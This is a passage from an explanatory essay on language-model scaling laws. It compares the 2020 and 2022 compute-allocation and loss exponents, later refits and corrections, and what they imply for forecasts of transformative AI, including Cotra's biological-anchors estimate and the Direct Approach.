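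They then trained five small models, with 0.8 million to 4.6 million total parameters. For the same runs, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate decay mattered much less. With a well-chosen learning rate for each model size, the exponent was 0.49 without decay, 0.46 with one decay schedule per model, and 0.49 with a separate schedule for each of six training lengths. Moving from one schedule to several therefore raised the exponent slightly, whereas Hoffmann's team had expected it to fall.

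*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also found that the exponents depend on whether embedding parameters are counted. In its two-layer transformers trained on text, the exponents for parameters and tokens were nearly equal with embeddings included, but the exponent for parameters was 0.74 without them.

### Correcting the 2020 experiment one step at a time

To find out why the two estimates differ, Porian and colleagues rebuilt the 2020 experiment and then changed it in stages. They did more than 900 training runs with models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. The collections were OpenWebText2, which resembles the text used to derive the 2020 law, and RefinedWeb, which resembles the web pages in MassiveText.

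They started from an exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had measured with a fixed batch size. The better-known 0.73 is adjusted using an estimate of the compute each run would have needed with much smaller batches. The table gives the exponent at each stage, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Set-up | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 set-up | 0.835 (0.82 to 0.85) | 0.864 (0.82 to 0.90) |
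| Last layer included in compute | 0.706 (0.69 to 0.72) | 0.699 (0.66 to 0.72) |
| Shorter warmup as well | 0.602 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.603 (0.57 to 0.63) |
| Decay matched to each run as well | 0.571 (0.56 to 0.59) | 0.574 (0.54 to 0.61) |
| Last layer, shorter warmup and tuned optimizer, without decay | 0.497 (0.49 to 0.50) | 0.518 (0.49 to 0.54) |

The 2020 study left the network's last layer out of its compute count. This layer uses a large multiplication to turn the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The study may have left it out because its models used the same table of numbers for this layer as for the input embeddings, which the study did not count. In Porian and colleagues' models, the omission excludes about 94% of the smallest model's compute and 8% of the largest model's. Including the layer lowered the exponent by 0.13 on RefinedWeb and 0.17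 on OpenWebText2.

**Warmup.** A warmup of 3,000 steps takes 1.57 billion tokens at the 2020 batch size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters needs only 100 million tokens, so its training would end before a tenth of the warmup was over. Small models therefore had to train for longer than was otherwise optimal. As the compute budget grew, the best number of tokens started too high and rose too slowly, so the best model size appeared to grow too fast. When the team set the warmup to as many tokens as the model has parameters, the exponent fell to 0.60.

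At these budgets, the best runs in the copied set-up never exceeded 10 billion tokens. On a schedule planned for 131 billion tokens, the learning rate falls by less than 1.5% over the first 10 billion, so the 2020 runs had effectively no learning-rate decay within that range. When the team gave every run its own complete decay, as Hoffmann's team had recommended, the exponent fell only from 0.60 to 0.57.

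The fixed batch of 524,288 tokens is too large for small models. At that size, a run of 100 million tokens updates the parameters fewer than 200 times. The team searched for the best batch size and learning rate on models of up to 108 million parameters and extrapolated to the larger ones. They also changed β2, which controls how many past steps the optimizer averages over. After tuning, batches ranged from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to about 1.3 million for the largest.

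With these settings and a constant learning rate, the exponent was 0.50 on RefinedWeb. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget, the fit gives a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. Learning-rate decay is therefore not needed to reproduce the 2022 exponent. Decay hardly changes the best split between parameters and tokens, but developers have good reason to use it because it lowers the loss substantially and the benefit persists in larger runs.

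How much of the gap each correction explains depends partly on the order in which they are applied. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned optimizer settings but went back to the long warmup and the incomplete compute count, the exponent was 0.717, close to the adjusted 0.73. This suggests that the batch-size adjustment in the 2020 study had already corrected most of the tuning problem, and that the difference between 0.73 and 0.50 comes mainly from the long warmup and from leaving the last layer out of the compute count.

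The tuning may be circular, because the team chose the optimizer settings in runs of 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the 2022 law gives. This could favour that ratio in the main experiment. The team examined how much better other ratios might do with settings tuned for them and judged that the effect was probably small. Even before any tuning, the exponent had fallen from about 0.85 to 0.60.

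### Where the two explanations agree and differ

Pearce and Song say the omission was of embedding parameters, while Porian and colleagues say it was of compute in the last layer. Looking up an input embedding takes almost no computation, unlike applying the last layer. But the input embedding table and the last layer's table are the same size, so the two corrections add nearly the same number to N. Both groups also found that learning-rate decay has little effect on the exponent and that the choice of learning rate matters in small models.

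The two studies disagree over how much of the difference the counting explains. In Pearce and Song's simulation, it accounts for almost the entire difference between 0.73 and 0.50, and they expect other factors to be minor. Porian and colleagues attribute less than half of a larger difference, from about 0.85 to 0.50, to counting the last layer. They also found a separate effect of warmup, which Pearce and Song did not examine. Porian and colleagues have stronger evidence on how much each factor contributes, because they changed each one in actual training runs, using about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song. The simulation also assumes that the 2022 formula holds for models with as few as 790 parameters, far fewer than the models used to fit it.

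This disagreement matters little for extrapolation, because all the errors shrink as models grow. The last layer takes up a negligible share of the compute, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of a long run, and the loss becomes less sensitive to the optimizer settings. The 0.73 exponent describes how small models behaved under one experimental setup, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for large ones.

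The same errors explain why the 2020 result seemed to hold for images, video and mathematics. According to Porian and colleagues, Henighan and colleagues used the same incomplete compute count and the same kind of long warmup in their experiments.

### Why the loss exponents look so different

The revised constants also raise γ, the exponent for how loss falls with compute, from 0.155 in the 2022 formula to 0.178. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.057 at a fixed batch size and 0.050 after their adjustment. Compared directly, these exponents suggest that models improve with compute three times as fast as the 2020 law implied.

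They describe different quantities, however. The 2020 exponent applies to the whole loss and the 2022 exponent to the reducible loss, L − E, a distinction that *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives as the reason for the apparent conflict. If the reducible loss falls with exponent γ, the whole loss falls with a local exponent of

γ × (L − E)/L

With γ = 0.155 and E = 1.69, the effective exponent of the total loss, γ(L − E)/L, is 0.068 at a loss of 3 nats, close to the 2020 figure. At 2 nats it is only 0.024, because most of the remaining loss is irreducible. So a forecaster who extends the 2020 loss law to large models will overestimate how fast the loss falls, even though the 2022 exponent is higher.

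Pearce and Song confirmed this with simulated curves. They fitted the 2020 form, with no irreducible loss and no embeddings, to small models that obey the 2022 formula, and found an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069. The agreement is only rough, and the 2022 value is less certain than the allocation exponent. Porian and colleagues, who also allowed for an irreducible loss, measured about 0.1 in their tuned runs.

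### A budget of 5 × 10^26 FLOP

The calculation below uses the published constants to show how much the two estimates differ in practice at the scale of a recent model. It assumes a training budget of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

Kaplan and colleagues give the best number of parameters as 1.3 × 10^9 × C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27, with C in petaFLOP/s-days. The budget is 5.8 million petaFLOP/s-days, so:

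- N = 1.3 × 10^9 × (5.8 × 10^6)^0.73 ≈ 1.1 × 10^14, or 110 trillion parameters
- D = 2 × 10^10 × (5.8 × 10^6)^0.27 ≈ 1.3 × 10^12, or 1.3 trillion tokens

These figures treat C as the minimum compute, but the constant for tokens already includes the doubling for training at the critical batch size. Training a model with 110 trillion parameters on 1.3 trillion tokens would therefore use about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. If 5 × 10^26 FLOP is the compute actually used, the minimum is half of that, which gives the previous section's model, with 68 trillion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues seem to have made the same conversion, since it reproduces their figure of 4.68 billion parameters at 10^21 FLOP.

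Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so the compute budget is C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². If C is 5 × 10^26, N is √(5 × 10^26/120), or 2.0 trillion parameters, and D is 41 trillion tokens.

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 constants, budget taken as minimum compute | 110 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 0.012 |
| 2020 constants, budget taken as compute used | 68 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.016 |
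| 20 tokens per parameter | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | 20 |
| Fitted formula of 2022, original constants | 0.9 trillion | 94 trillion | 106 |

The fitted formula differs from the 20-to-1 rule by a factor of about two in each direction, while the 2020 constants give a model at least 33 times as large as the rule does.

Almost all of that gap comes from extrapolation. If the budget is taken as compute used, the 2020 constants and the 20-to-1 rule give the same model size, about a billion parameters, at 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is within the range of the 2020 experiments. Above that budget, the gap grows by a factor of 1.7 for every tenfold increase in compute, because the exponents differ by 0.23. Grok 4's budget is 6.6 orders of magnitude higher.

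## How firmly the revised exponents are known

Forecasters extend the 2022 exponents about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, roughly as far as others had extended the 2020 exponents. The fitted loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues is the part of their study that turned out to be faulty, but it matters most for forecasting because it is the only one of their three methods that predicts a loss.

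### The refit of the 2022 formula

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the measurements from a chart in the 2022 paper. The chart shows each training run as a dot, with its position giving the model size and compute and its colour giving the final loss. They read each dot's coordinates from the image file and matched its colour to the chart's colour scale. Since the scale has 256 shades for losses from 2 to 5 nats, each loss is accurate only to about 0.01 nats. They recovered data for 245 of the more than 400 runs this way. They left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which had unusually high losses, and fitted the three-term formula to the other 240.

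| Constant | Published in 2022, unrounded | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Allocation exponent, β/(α+β) | 0.46 | 0.513 | 0.02 |
| Loss exponent for compute, αβ/(α+β) | 0.155 | 0.178 | not given |

The main changes are in β and E. At 100 billion tokens, the refit lowers the token term from 0.30 to 0.20 nats and raises E, the irreducible loss, by 0.12 nats. The two versions therefore predict almost the same loss at that token count, but in the refit, adding data can remove less of it.

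Besiroglu and colleagues found two faults in the original fit. The first was rounding. The 2022 paper prints β as 0.28, but comments in its source file give 0.2849, and at 100 billion tokens this difference alone makes the token term 13% too large. The second was that Hoffmann's team averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it, which made the error values so small that the program searching for the best constants stopped too early. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed this. Rounding caused most of the misfit, but even the unrounded constants fit the data significantly worse than the new ones.

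The early stop also explains why the published interval for the allocation exponent is so narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455. Each time Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to a random sample of the runs, the constants barely moved from their starting values. The refit's 80% interval is about 0.05 wide, 50 times the published width. Because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the published one would take about 600,000 runs.

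With the new constants, the formula agrees with the other two methods. For Chinchilla's budget, it gives 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to the actual model. The published constants gave 40 billion parameters. For 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the new constants give 2.3 trillion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, or about 16 tokens per parameter instead of the 106 in the previous section's table.

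The result is still sensitive to a few runs. When the team put the five excluded runs back, β rose to 0.45, with a standard error of 0.05. With α at 0.345, the formula β/(α+β) would give an allocation exponent of 0.57, although the paper lists 0.512 for this fit.

### Later tests of the allocation exponent

The fit also depends on the size of each model, and the sizes in the 2022 paper are ambiguous. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* recalculated the parameter counts of 50 models from their listed dimensions. The standard formula gave sizes that differed from the printed ones for every model, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. A variant that counts five weight matrices in each attention layer instead of four matched 44 of the 50 printed sizes. Fits with all three sets of sizes gave similar constants and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. In each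 fit, the ratio fell by 0.6 to 1.2 for every tenfold increase in compute, but the uncertainty is too large to tell whether this decline is real.

The same study then deliberately distorted the model sizes. Multiplying them all by one factor changes the constant A and the best ratio, but hardly affects α. Adding the same number of parameters to every model does change α, because the addition is a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. Additions and subtractions of up to 40 million parameters, almost the size of the smallest model, moved α between 0.199 and 0.481. If β stays at 0.366, the allocation exponent then ranges from 0.65 down to 0.43. Leaving out the embeddings, as Kaplan and colleagues did, is roughly equivalent to such a subtraction and shifts the exponent in the same direction.

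The three-term formula is an assumption. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* avoided it by training a small neural network on the 240 rebuilt runs to predict the loss from N and D. On held-out runs, the network's squared error was about half the formula's. Its predicted best splits between N and D at each compute budget gave an allocation exponent of 0.482 and a token exponent of 0.504. These should add up to one but add up to 0.986, so the method has a numerical error of at least 0.01. The network's predictions gave a loss exponent for compute of 0.16.

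The paper also fitted a separate curve of loss against tokens for each model size. The token exponent mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.41, so the formula's single β averages over real variation. But the separate curves have many more adjustable constants, so they were bound to fit better than the single formula.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the design of transformers determines the exponents. According to their theory, the loss falls in proportion to 1/width, because a model stores more features than it has dimensions, and to 1/depth, because the layers average out one another's errors. It also falls as D^(−1/3) because of the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. If width and depth grow together, N grows as the cube of the width, so the loss from limited model size falls as N^(−1/3). With α and β both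 equal to 1/3, the allocation exponent is exactly 1/2 and the loss exponent for compute is 1/6.

Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis that needs more verification. They sorted the rebuilt runs by compute and found that the best model size at seven budgets grew as C^0.51. For Farseer, a model family from another group, they found C^0.52 across 18 budgets. However, they assumed exponents of one third when locating each best size, which weakens the test. When they let the exponents vary, the Farseer runs gave 0.30 for parameters and 0.349 for tokens, with standard errors of about 0.01. The parameter exponent is therefore about three standard errors below one third, and the two values together imply an allocation exponent of 0.54.

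| Analysis | Data | Allocation exponent | Loss exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula as published in 2022 | Runs of the 2022 study | 0.46 | 0.155 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 240 rebuilt runs | 0.513 | 0.178 |
| *On the origin of neural scaling laws* | 240 rebuilt runs | 0.482 | 0.16 |
| Liu and Gore, best sizes by budget | 235 rebuilt runs | 0.51 | 1/6, assumed |
| Liu and Gore, best sizes by budget | Farseer | 0.52 | 1/6, assumed |

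Every row except the last uses runs from the 2022 study. Agreement among those rows shows that the choice of fitting method matters little, but it doesn't rule out a flaw in the experiments themselves. The independent evidence comes from Farseer, the tuned runs of Porian and colleagues, which gave 0.50 and 0.52, and developers' own studies. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, Google's report on PaLM 2 and DeepSeek's paper on its first large language model both found that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate.

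The best ratio of tokens to parameters is less certain than the exponent. For the 2022 runs, Liu and Gore report 36.4 tokens per parameter, with an error of 2.1, from a fit with separate terms for width and depth. Their simpler fit to the same runs uses a single term for model size and implies about 24. The choice of formula shifts the ratio by far more than the stated error. They find a ratio of 21 for Farseer and 60, with an error of 38, for the Pythia model family.

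### Why the loss exponent is less certain

A researcher can find the best model size for a given budget by comparing the models' losses, without knowing the irreducible loss. Estimating the loss exponent does require a value for the irreducible loss, because the exponent describes how fast the loss approaches it, and no experiment has come close enough to measure it directly.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* fitted a loss floor plus a power law of compute to the losses of models with 46 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Loosening the upper limit on the floor raised the fitted floor from 0.01 to 1.05 nats and the loss exponent from 0.048 to 0.074.

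The two curves are hard to tell apart within the range of the data but diverge beyond it. At 7 × 10^20 FLOP, near the largest budget in the study, the first predicts a loss of 2.49 nats and the second 2.51. At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, they predict 1.31 and 1.59. Reaching a loss of 1.6 nats would take about 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the first curve and 3.5 × 10^26 on the second, roughly 40 times as much.

A curve with two power-law terms fitted the same losses best. One term has an exponent of about 0.2 and fades early, and the other has an exponent of about 0.03 and dominates at large budgets. If losses follow this curve, an exponent fitted to small models overstates how fast large ones improve.

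The way researchers count compute also affects the exponent. On the same runs, it was 0.065 without embeddings, 0.074 with them, and 0.069 under a DeepSeek formula that counts attention operations instead.

The paper also extracted data from a chart spanning about ten orders of magnitude of compute in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report. A power law without a floor gave an exponent of 0.067, while one with a floor gave 0.120 and fitted much better. Including the value of about 0.1 from Porian and colleagues, estimates of the exponent for reducible loss range from about 0.07 to 0.18. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute at an exponent of 0.178, but 320 times at 0.120.

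### Changes of exponent and changes of constant

An improvement in training may reduce the compute needed for a given loss by the same factor at every scale, which changes only a constant in the scaling law. If the factor grows with scale, an exponent has changed. A forecaster can correct for a changed constant with a single factor, but the correction for a changed exponent grows with every order of magnitude.

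Better optimizers seem to change mainly the scaling law's constant. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, the best new optimizer used up to 40% less compute than AdamW, the usual choice. The exponents for large compute budgets were nearly the same for all five optimizers, between 0.029 and 0.030, although according to the study, larger experiments are needed to confirm this.

The evidence is mixed on whether the best allocation depends on the training data. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar allocation exponents for web pages and code. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, DeepSeek's team found that the best allocation does depend on data quality, with fewer tokens per parameter for better data.

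*On the origin of neural scaling laws* gives a clearer case of data changing an exponent. In one experiment, small transformers learned from artificial text in which each token depended only on the one before it. The parameter exponent was 0.98, compared with about 0.5 for real text under the same settings. It was 0.55 and 0.50 for text generated by one- and two-layer transformers, respectively. The token exponent stayed near 0.5 throughout. Simpler text thus made extra parameters more effective and lowered the allocation exponent to about 0.36.

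Liu and Gore expect data to affect mainly the constants, but they suggest that the exponents may depend on the data early in training, when a model's predictions are still vague. Later, when the model assigns high probability to a few tokens, the softmax would determine the exponents. Small experiments may therefore exaggerate how much data composition matters for frontier models.

The training set-up can also shift the allocation exponent. When the same small transformers were trained with maximal update parameterization, a different rule for setting initial values and learning rates as models get wider, the exponent was 0.42. The paper calls this evidence preliminary because the networks had only two or four layers and processed 50 tokens at a time.

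*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to the network itself, with hyperparameters tuned separately for each design. The boundary operator rescales the signal passing between groups of layers and adds back the output of the first group. Model growth starts with a shallower network and deepens it partway through training by copying its middle layers. The table shows how many times as much compute a standard transformer needs to reach the same loss.

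| Change to the standard transformer | At 10^18 FLOP | At 10^20 FLOP | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More layers relative to width | 1.08 | 1.08 | Constant |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 | Exponent |
| Boundary operator and growth | 1.30 | 1.55 | Exponent |

On a second dataset, Chen and colleagues estimate a 1.6-fold advantage for the design with growth at 10^20 FLOP and project a 2.7-fold advantage at 10^25. This widening requires a loss exponent only about 5% higher than the standard transformer's. To test the extrapolation, they trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with growth at eight times the largest budget used in the fit, and its loss was 0.03 nats below the prediction. This result supports the curve for growth, but they estimated the standard transformer's loss at that budget from its own fitted curve. The projection to 10^25 FLOP extends almost four orders of magnitude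 beyond the test budget.

The allocation exponent stayed at about 0.5 in these experiments. For each design, the best ratio of tokens to parameters showed no trend across five compute budgets, although it was only 5 for the standard transformer and 7 to 8 with growth.

### What the remaining errors cost

The estimates of the allocation exponent for ordinary language-model training range from roughly 0.48 to 0.54. If a forecaster's value is wrong by 0.04, the predicted best model size will be off by a factor of 10^(0.04 × 5), or about 1.6, over five orders of magnitude of compute.

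The refitted law shows how much compute such a mistake wastes. At the optimum, the parameter term makes up a share a of the reducible loss, and the token term makes up the rest. If a developer spends the same budget on a model k times the best size, the parameter term changes by a factor of k^(−α). Because the model then gets only 1/k as many tokens, the token term changes by k^β. The reducible loss therefore changes by a factor of

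a · k^(−α) + (1 − a) · k^β

Raising this factor to the power 1/γ converts it into compute. The result doesn't depend on the size of the budget, and it is nearly the same whether a model is too large or too small by a given factor.

| Error in model size | Rise in reducible loss | Compute relative to an optimal run with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.4% | 1.08 times |
| 2 times | 3.1% | 1.19 times |
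| 4 times | 12.5% | 1.9 times |

At Chinchilla's budget, a model twice or half the best size would have a loss only 0.005 nats higher, so the wide uncertainty about the best ratio is less serious than it looks. For runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues consider anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter consistent with their fit. At 10^26 FLOP, that range gives models of 2.0 trillion to 0.65 trillion parameters, with a central estimate of 1.0 trillion. A model at either end would therefore differ from the central estimate by at most a factor of two, and would need at most about a fifth more compute to match its loss.

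Large errors waste much more compute. At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the 2020 constants give a model with 68 trillion parameters, about 30 times the best size under the refitted law. By that law, an optimal run could reach the same loss with a thirtieth of the compute. This estimate is only rough, because it applies the formula at a ratio of tokens to parameters far below any in the fitted data.

An error of 0.04 in the loss exponent has a much larger effect than the same error in the allocation exponent. For example, a target that requires 100,000 times the compute of an existing run at a loss exponent of 0.178 would require 28 times that amount at 0.138, but only an eighth of it at 0.218. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the target would become feasible about two years later at 0.138 and 1.3 years earlier at 0.218. The 8% of compute wasted by the error in the allocation exponent would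 delay it by less than three weeks.

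## Compute needed to reach a fixed model size or a fixed loss

The 2022 law's effect on a compute forecast depends on whether the forecaster specifies a future system's size or its loss. A compute-optimal model of a given size needs more compute than under the 2020 law because it needs more data, but reaching a given loss takes less compute than it would with the 2020 allocation.

### From the brain to a compute requirement

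Cotra starts from her central estimate of the human brain's computation, about 10^15 FLOP/s. She assumes that a transformative model would use ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second (a second of the model's experience when it runs at human speed). She chose the factor of ten to account for how sophisticated the network designs of 2020 seemed compared with the brain.

To turn this into a number of parameters, Cotra notes that typical networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input. She expects 0.1 to 10 of these passes a second to be enough, based on the firing rate of synapses, the speed of speech and reading, and human reaction times. Each parameter would then account for 0.1 to 1,000 operations a second. Cotra uses about 30, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters. That is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain and about 1,700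 times the number of parameters in GPT-3.

The training compute then follows from

C = F × H × 1,700 · N^0.8

F is the computation per subjective second and N is the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon, which is how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether one version of the model is better than another. The number of data points, each one horizon long, is 1,700 · N^0.8, or 6.5 × 10^14 for a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters.

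With a horizon of 32 seconds, these central values give about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Cotra combined probability distributions over the inputs instead of single values. Her published medians are about 10^31 FLOP for short horizons, 3 × 10^34 for horizons of around nine hours, and 10^38 for horizons of around a year.

She based the exponent of 0.8 largely on the 2020 results of Kaplan and colleagues. It is close to the 0.74 in their overfitting rule and far above the 0.37 in their compute-optimal rule, so she already assumed much more data than the compute-optimal rule required. For a model 100,000 times as large as an existing one, the rules give the following increases in compute.

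| Data rule | Data grows as | Compute grows as | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 law, compute-optimal | N^0.37 | N^1.37 | 7 million times |
| 2020 law, overfitting | N^0.74 | N^1.74 | 500 million times |
| Cotra | N^0.8 | N^1.8 | 1 billion times |
| 2022 law | N | N^2 | 10 billion times |

A forecaster who had used the compute-optimal rule of 2020 would have to raise the requirement about 1,400-fold. Cotra's rises only tenfold.

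### A tenfold increase and a few years

When the 2022 law appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* suggested that it had implications for Cotra's report. The researcher Jacob Hilton replied with the comparison in the last two rows of the table. He wrote that if transformative models are 100,000 times larger than current ones, they would need ten times more compute than the report estimated. He estimated a delay of a few years for a forecaster who gives full weight to the hypotheses based on brain-sized networks.

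Hilton's factor depends on which existing model the forecaster scales up from, but comparing the two data rules directly gives nearly the same answer. If one of Cotra's data points counts as one token, her rule (1,700 · N^0.8) and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter (20N) give the same amount of data at 4.4 billion parameters. Above that size, the 20-token rule requires more data. At 3 × 10^14 parameters, it requires 6 × 10^15 tokens, about nine times as many as Cotra's rule.

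The revision hardly matters near or below the crossing point. In one example, Cotra estimates that training a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That total corresponds to 3 billion parameters, although her printed formula uses 10^11. At 3 billion parameters, the two rules agree to within 10%. Her genome hypothesis assumes a model with 750 million parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. The 2022 rule lowers the data requirement for a model of that size by about 30%. Two other hypotheses, based on the computation in a human lifetime and in evolution, use no data rule, so the revision does not change them.

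At Cotra's growth rates for the years after 2025, a tenfold increase in the compute needed means a delay of 3.7 years, in line with Hilton's estimate. At fivefold growth a year, the delay is only 1.4 years. The shorter delay is probably more accurate, since effective compute has grown faster than Cotra assumed, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

The delay is also smaller for a forecaster who was already unsure of the exponent. nostalgebraist found that Cotra's prior was broad, with substantial weight on data growing in proportion to model size or faster, and concluded that the 2022 result was less relevant than it had seemed. When a model is scaled from 4.4 billion to 3 × 10^14 parameters, raising the data exponent by 0.1 roughly triples the compute requirement. A prior that extends from 0.6 to 1.0 therefore already covers almost two orders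 of magnitude in compute, and the 2022 result is at the upper end of that range.

A factor of ten is small compared with the other uncertainty in the forecast. Cotra says the effective horizon is her biggest source of uncertainty, and she considers anything from one second to several years plausible. Her median compute requirements for short and long horizons differ by a factor of ten million.

### Why a better allocation can raise a forecast

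Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected in the same discussion that the 2022 result should shorten forecasts overall, because developers had learned to reach any given performance with less compute. The objection is hard to fault as a claim about capabilities. Developers can still train models the old way, so finding a better way can't increase the compute needed for any capability.

nostalgebraist agreed that the actual date should come earlier, unless data became scarce. Cotra's forecast moves later all the same, because she derives the parameter count from the brain and keeps it fixed. Her method looks for the date at which developers can train a model that costs about as much to run as a brain, however good smaller models have become by then. Cotra herself accepted in 2022 that a model of the size she had fixed would need more data than she had thought.

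The refitted law gives compute estimates for both positions. Under Cotra's data rule, a language model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would train on 6.5 × 10^14 tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP by the 6ND formula. Training the same model on 20 tokens per parameter takes 1.1 × 10^31 FLOP. A model with 1.1 × 10^14 parameters trained on 1.4 × 10^15 tokens would reach the same loss as the first run with about 9 × 10^29 FLOP. Relative to the first run, the compute requirement therefore rises ninefold if model size is fixed and falls by a quarter if loss is fixed. The absolute figures mean little because these runs are six or seven orders of magnitude larger than Chinchilla's.

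Which adjustment is right depends on whether a transformative model has to be as large as a brain. Kokotajlo suggested lowering the estimate of how many parameters it needs. One argument for this is that an animal can double its training data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, and both are very difficult. Evolution may therefore have produced brains much larger than would be optimal if animals could get data as easily as developers can.

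Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, assumes that a person takes in 100,000 words a day for 50 years, at two tokens per word. That comes to about 3.7 billion tokens, though the post gives a much smaller total. The brain has at least 27,000 synapses for each of these tokens, while the usual 2022 rule gives a model 20 tokens for each parameter. The comparison overstates the gap because people also learn from sight, sound and touch, but the brain clearly does not follow the 2022 rule.

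There is still a case for the size anchor. Cotra argues that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. A small network trained on a great deal of text could match a larger one's loss on ordinary text and still learn more slowly from a few new examples, so equal loss doesn't establish that the smaller network would learn efficiently enough.

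Nardo points out that the 2022 law shortens the forecast if the forecaster fixes the amount of data instead of model size, because data grows faster with compute under that law. Nardo's upper estimate for the language experienced over two million years of human ancestry is 1.5 × 10^14 tokens. Under the 2020 constants, a compute-optimal run would need a budget of about 2 × 10^34 FLOP to use that many tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 6 × 10^27 FLOP. The revision lowers this requirement by more than six orders of magnitude, although it raises the requirement for a brain-sized model.

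### The compute PaLM needed for its loss

Nardo used PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google presented in 2022, to show how much compute the older allocation wasted. The 2022 formula predicts a loss of 1.94 nats for PaLM, assuming 585 billion training tokens. It predicts the same loss for a 45-billion-parameter model trained on 1.75 trillion tokens, which takes 25.1% of the compute. At an estimated training cost of $12 million, Google would have wasted about $9 million.

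The token count seems to be wrong. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, and Nardo's figure is exactly three quarters of that. This is the usual ratio of words to tokens, so the figure is probably a word count. The estimate also uses the originally published formula, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. The table shows the share of PaLM's compute that an optimal run would need to reach the same loss, with each correction made separately and then together.

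| Loss formula | 585 billion tokens | 780 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| As published in 2022 | 24% | 28% |
| Refitted | 51% | 58% |

Nardo's figure is slightly above the 24% in the table because it comes from a rounded allocation rule instead of the exact optimum. Correcting the token count makes little difference, but the refit roughly doubles the share of PaLM's compute needed to reach the same loss. At 780 billion tokens, the loss from limited data is 0.19 nats under the published formula and 0.09 under the refit, so there is less to gain from adding tokens. With both corrections, the best run for PaLM's loss has about 117 billion parameters and 2.1 trillion tokens. That run would have saved Google about 42% of the compute, or $5 million of the $12 million.

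This saving is relative to the compute PaLM used. The revision may raise the estimate for a forecaster who had used the 2020 loss law to predict the compute needed for a given loss. Nardo compared the two laws across a wide range of model sizes and token counts and found that the 2022 law mostly predicts a higher loss. For example, the 2020 compute law gives about 4 × 10^22 FLOP for a loss of 1.95 nats, and the refit gives 1.5 × 10^24. For 1.8 nats, the 2020 law gives 2 × 10^23 FLOP, but under the refit no amount of compute is enough because the irreducible loss is 1.82.

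These comparisons are rough because the two studies used different text and split it into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token. Nardo doesn't treat the 2020 law's lower predictions as a reason for longer forecasts, because that law has to fail at large scales in any case. Correcting the law doesn't increase the compute needed to train any given model.

### Inferring a requirement from the loss law

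A forecaster who uses a loss law to predict transformative AI has to know which loss is low enough. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, propose finding it with a method called the Direct Approach. They assume that a model is at least as competent as the people who produced a body of work if an expert can't tell its output from theirs. The question is then how much text the expert has to read before noticing a difference.

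If the irreducible loss E equals the entropy of the text, the reducible loss, L − E, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

Suppose an ideal judge starts with even odds on whether a text is human or generated. Each token shifts the logarithm of the odds towards the right answer by about L − E nats on average. To be 90% confident, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, which is a shift of log 9, or 2.2 nats. The judge is wrong one time in ten, so the average net shift towards the right answer is (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.2, or 1.76 nats. The judge therefore needs about 1.76/(L − E) tokens on average.

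Human judges miss much of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu represent this by a slowdown factor s, which multiplies the number of tokens:

k = 1.76 · s / (L − E)

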